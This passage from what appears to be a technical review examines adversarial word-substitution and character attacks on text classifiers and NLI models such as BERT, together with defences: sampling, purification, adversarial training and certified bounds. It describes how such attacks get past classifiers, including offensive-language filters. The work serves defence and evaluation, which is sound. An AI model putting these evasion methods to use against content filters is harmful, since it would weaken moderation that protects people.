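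These results may not carry over fully to text. An attacker with a copy of an image classifier can adjust every pixel by a tiny amount in the most harmful direction, but in text can only swap one word for another. However, few people have tried as hard to break text defences. According to the review *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (June 2026), no attacker has yet worked backwards through any of the text purifiers it covers, although attackers have done this with image purifiers. Where researchers did adapt an attack to a text defence, as with accent marks against OCR, the defence failed badly.

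### Informed attackers who do worse

A weak adaptive attack can be worse than none, because it gives false confidence. Tramèr and colleagues see a warning sign when an adaptive attack does about as well as one that ignores the defence. They found an example in a defence that mixes each image with others before classifying it. The defended model's accuracy was about 63% under an attack that ignored the mixing and 57% under the designers' adaptive attack. A better attack cut it to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% of the same model without the defence.

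The same sign appears in work on text. In *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022) classify 100 random samples of a text, each containing 30% of its words or sentences, and take a majority vote. Most attacks change only a few words, so many samples contain little of the damage. Attackers succeeded on roughly 13 to 36% of reviews and news stories when they didn't know about the sampling, but on only 1 to 10% when they ran their search through it.

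Rusert and Srinivasan present the second result as good news, and put it down partly to the unreliable feedback that random samples give an attacker. However, an attacker who knows about the sampling can still run the attack that ignores it. The success rate against a competent informed attacker should therefore be at least as high as against an uninformed one, and the 1 to 10% mostly measures how badly the standard attacks cope with noise. (The informed attacks also faced 30 samples per text instead of 100, and the test covered only 100 texts per dataset.)

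The results for random synonym swaps on film reviews need the same correction, because accuracy was also higher when TextFooler could query the defended system than on ready-made examples. The accuracy on ready-made examples, 59.6%, is the safer figure to quote, and a better attack might lower it further.

Sampling also looks unsuitable for NLI, though Rusert and Srinivasan did not test it on that task. A sample of three tenths of an average MNLI text is about three words. Even on news stories, which average 43 words, TextFooler succeeded 70% of the time against BERT when the samples were whole sentences.

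### When the correct label changes

A test normally counts an attack as successful if the predicted label changes, whether or not the new label is wrong. Suppose a classifier gets 100 items right and an attack changes its answer on 80 of them, giving an attack success rate of 80%. If people would give 24 of those 80 items a different label after the attack, only 56 of the changes are errors, and the true success rate is 56%.

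This also inflates the apparent value of a defence. Suppose a preprocessing step restores the original label on 30 of the 80 items, but the correct label has changed for nine of those 30 (30%). The published gain would be 30 items. If the classifier's answers on those nine were right before the step restored the original labels, the real gain would be 12, because the step corrected 21 errors and introduced nine.

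How often labels change depends heavily on what researchers ask people. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of film and business reviews. The average answer was 3.28 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), below the 4 they considered acceptable. They then tightened the attack's limits until people agreed on average. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required the original and altered sentences to be at least 0.98 similar, and used a grammar checker to reject changes that introduced new errors.

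The table shows the attack success rate (%) against BERT on NLI with TextFooler's usual limits, with all the stricter limits, and with one of the stricter limits removed.

| Limits on the attack | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| Stricter | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Stricter, without the word limit | 69.8 | 82.7 |
| Stricter, without the sentence limit | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| Stricter, without the grammar check | 9.0 | 15.4 |

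On these figures, an undefended BERT resists synonym attacks under strict similarity limits better than most defended models resist attacks under loose ones. But Morris and colleagues set the strict limits using ratings of reviews, and nobody rated the NLI items. Similarity of meaning is also the wrong test for NLI, where a substitution is valid if the label stays correct. If "bus" becomes "tram" in the premise "A man is waiting for a bus", the meaning changes, but "The man is asleep" still contradicts it. Changing "man" to "person" hardly alters the meaning but can change the label.

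Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reached a more extreme conclusion, that 96 to 99% of successful word-substitution attacks fail to preserve meaning. They showed crowdworkers single replacements with a few words of context. People at least somewhat agreed that the meaning survived for 24% of TextFooler's replacements and 7% of BERT-Attack's. The estimate for whole texts assumes that every replacement must pass, and that each passes independently:

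share of valid attacks = Σ p(i) × qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, and q is the share of replacements that pass. With q = 0.24, 24% of attacks that change one word are valid, but only 1.4% of attacks that change three words are. On average, about 4% of TextFooler's attacks were valid.

The texts were news stories and business reviews, where attacks often have to change several words. An attack on an eight-word hypothesis usually changes one or two, so with the same q, 6 to 24% of attacks would be valid. These figures are about whether attacks preserve meaning. Attacks preserve the label more often, 85% of the time in Jin and colleagues' check on SNLI. Hauser and colleagues point out that the limits set by Morris and colleagues exclude some replacements that people accept.

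In the largest check that covers NLI, *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 kinds of attack to five GLUE tasks, including MNLI and RTE, and had five people label the results. At least four people agreed on the original label for only about 10% of the examples. Some of that loss reflects the difficulty of NLI itself, since annotators often disagree even about unaltered pairs. On the examples that passed, a large ELECTRA model's average score was 41.69, down from 93.16 on the ordinary tasks. Of the automatically generated examples, Wang and colleagues had kept only those that fooled three different models, so the drop shows that valid attacks exist but not that they are common.

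Better attack programs may not solve the problem of substitutions that change a text's correct label. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), people who wrote the substitutions preserved sentiment no better than the best algorithms did. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), 59% of one attack's examples and 50% of another's kept their label in a small check on financial news. The paper says these rates vary widely between studies because there is no standard way to measure them.

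For NLI, Jin and colleagues' 85% is the most relevant figure because it concerns labels. TextFooler may have changed the correct label of 15% of the SNLI items it appeared to turn into errors. If BERT chose the new correct label for those items, its accuracy under attack was about 17%, not 4%. That is still a severe failure, but a measured gain of five or ten points from a defence against such an attack may reflect very little real improvement.

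### Comparison with retraining

In adversarial training, developers retrain a model on attacked texts with their original labels. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes it as one of the few defences to keep any advantage under the adaptive tests that Tramèr and colleagues recommend. It works best where attacks take little computation to generate. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) notes that an image attack may need only one to five calculations of the model's gradient, whereas word-substitution attacks need dozens of queries per item.

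Some attacks on NLI models rarely succeed after retraining. Jieyu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Training NLI Models Through Universal Adversarial Attack*, searched for strings of irrelevant words that, when they replace the whole hypothesis, make a model give the same label whatever the premise. They repeatedly fine-tuned the model on these strings and searched for new ones. The attack's average success rate on SNLI and MNLI fell from above 79% to below 5%, while accuracy on ordinary items stayed similar. This is stronger evidence than a test with a fixed attack, because they renewed the attack against each retrained model. But the result may not extend to attacks that replace a single word with a synonym, since those hypotheses are very different from meaningless strings.

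Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, put one misleading word in front of the hypothesis. For entailment items, one such word is "nobody", because 96% of the SNLI hypotheses that contain it are contradictions. They then fine-tuned ELECTRA-small on 6,000 items, half of them with such words added. The table gives the model's accuracy on SNLI (%).

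| Correct label | Clean, before | Attacked, before | Clean, after | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.23 | 25.78 | 88.92 | 90.13 |
| Neutral | 86.70 | 25.76 | 84.81 | 87.53 |
| Contradiction | 91.06 | 83.63 | 91.16 | 91.96 |

The recovery looks complete, though the retrained model loses one or two points on clean entailment and neutral items. Oddly, it did slightly better on attacked items than on clean ones for every label. The words added in the attack depend on the correct label, so "nobody" goes in front of entailed hypotheses. If the training items followed the same pattern, the model may have learned to treat an initial "nobody" as a sign of entailment. Putting "nobody" in front of neutral and contradictory hypotheses would test this. Verma and Agarwal also did not search for new attack words after retraining, so they tested the retrained model only against the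 original ones.

Results conflict on whether adversarial training makes models more robust to word substitution. It helped in Bao and colleagues' test on MNLI, though less than random synonym swaps did. Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to a set of film reviews and found no significant change in robustness over five training runs, which contradicts what Jin and colleagues had reported.

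The number and variety of training examples may explain some of the disagreement. In every training batch, Hauser and colleagues replaced the words that mattered most to the model with loosely related ones, without running a full attack. This cut TextFooler's success rate from 90.47% to 29.79% on business reviews and from 84.99% to 52.37% on news stories, without a meaningful loss of clean accuracy.

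Hauser and colleagues also tried random word swaps at test time, adding up the scores of eight altered copies of each text. Without retraining, the swaps cut TextFooler's success rate on news stories to 10.32%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 87.89%. With retraining, the success rate was 3.93% and clean accuracy was 93.84%, evidently because the model had learned to tolerate the swaps. They describe the swaps as reversing attacks, which suggests that they applied them to finished adversarial examples, so the low success rates may not hold against an attacker who can query the whole system.

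*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) gives a fairer comparison of SEM, the defence that merges synonyms, with several kinds of training. The table shows percentage accuracy for a bidirectional LSTM on clean text and under the most damaging of three synonym attacks. ATFL and ASCC are forms of adversarial training, and IBP is a form of certified training.

| Defence | Film reviews | Yahoo questions |
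|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 → 0.2 | 74.7 → 6.5 |
| SEM | 86.8 → 61.9 | 72.3 → 55.4 |
| ATFL | 85.1 → 72.2 | 73.6 → 60.3 |
| ASCC | 84.3 → 74.2 | 70.7 → 61.7 |
| IBP | 77.6 → 67.5 | 54.3 → 47.0 |

Both forms of adversarial training beat SEM under attack, by about 5 to 12 points. SEM still provides most of the protection they do, and it loses less clean accuracy on film reviews. Its 61.9% on film reviews is far below the 89.3% in its original test, partly because that test used BERT, and probably also because two of the three attacks here drew synonyms from sources other than SEM's word vectors. None of these tests used NLI data.

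### What a certificate guarantees

Certified training aims to prove that no permitted change can alter the label. The developer first lists the allowed replacements for each word, for example its eight nearest neighbours among the word vectors. An eight-word hypothesis would have 9⁸, or about 43 million, versions. Interval bound propagation (IBP) avoids trying them all. It calculates the range of values each word's vector could take and passes these ranges through the network to find the range of possible scores for each label. The item is certified if the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label.

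The ranges widen as they pass through the network, so a model may not be certified on an item even when no attack could change its answer. RobEn's worst-case accuracy is exact, so it avoids this problem. The guarantee also covers only the substitutions on the list. Bouri and colleagues point out that many certified methods assume the defender has the attacker's synonym list, which is rarely realistic. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an image attack that goes beyond the permitted changes and still obtains a certificate for the wrong label.

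For NLI, a certificate can even guarantee a wrong answer if the list allows a replacement such as "person" for "man" in the premise alone. In a useful list for NLI, the replacements allowed in one sentence would have to depend on the other sentence.

The S-GBT method extends an earlier one from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025). The earlier method calculates a limit M on how steeply each output can change with each input number, and trains the model to keep these limits small. S-GBT adds a limit T on how quickly that steepness can itself change, which matters when several replacements act together. For a change δ in the input, the change in output i is at most

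Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

Bouri and colleagues say this gives tighter guarantees, but the second sum in the formula can only loosen the bound. The first sum is already a valid bound because M limits the steepness everywhere between the original and altered inputs. Any benefit must come from training the model to behave more smoothly.

S-GBT's headline result, 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo questions, is also uncertified. It is a convolutional network's accuracy under one attack, counting only items the network had answered correctly before the attack. The network's clean accuracy was only 63.3%, so it got about 57% of all items right under attack. The earlier method had a clean accuracy of 72.8% and a published accuracy of 67.3% under the same attack. If the 67.3% also counts only items first answered correctly, it amounts to 49% of all items, and S-GBT is ahead. But every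 other method in the comparison scores lower under attack than on clean text, as it would if the figures covered all items. In that case, S-GBT is about ten points behind.

Bouri and colleagues derived S-GBT only for LSTMs and convolutional networks. The method covers replaced words but not added or deleted ones, and it would need new mathematics before it could protect a BERT classifier.

### The case for preprocessing

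A company that filters posts through another firm's classifier, such as Google's Perspective, cannot retrain the model but can change the text it submits. Rusert and Srinivasan designed their sampling defence partly for this situation. One preprocessing step can also serve several classifiers, whereas each classifier, and each new version of it, needs its own adversarial training.

Retrained models can also fail against new attacks. *SEPP* (2021) calls the need to retrain the main drawback of earlier text defences, because it leaves them sensitive to unfamiliar kinds of adversarial text. Moraffah and colleagues argue that purification needs no prior knowledge of the attack. *MaskPure* (2024), which masks and refills random words, reports stronger results than recent defences that use adversarial training. However, it is one of the purifiers that have not yet been tested against a fully adapted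 attack, so that ranking could change.

For some attacks, a simple fix is enough. In *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022), a clean-up step cut the average success of an attack with look-alike characters from 37 to 7. Another attack removed all the spaces and added the word "love", and splitting the text back into words halved the damage. The paper's own attack, which replaces whole words, got past such steps.

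Exact repairs, such as deleting zero-width characters, are also the least open to doubts about adaptive attacks and changed labels. To get past them, the attacker has to switch to a different trick, as Meta's red team did. Synonym tables and language-model rewriters don't provide this assurance, because they rely on guesses about which changes matter. Before relying on the published gain for those defences, a developer who controls the classifier should run an adapted attack and compare the result with that of a retrained model.
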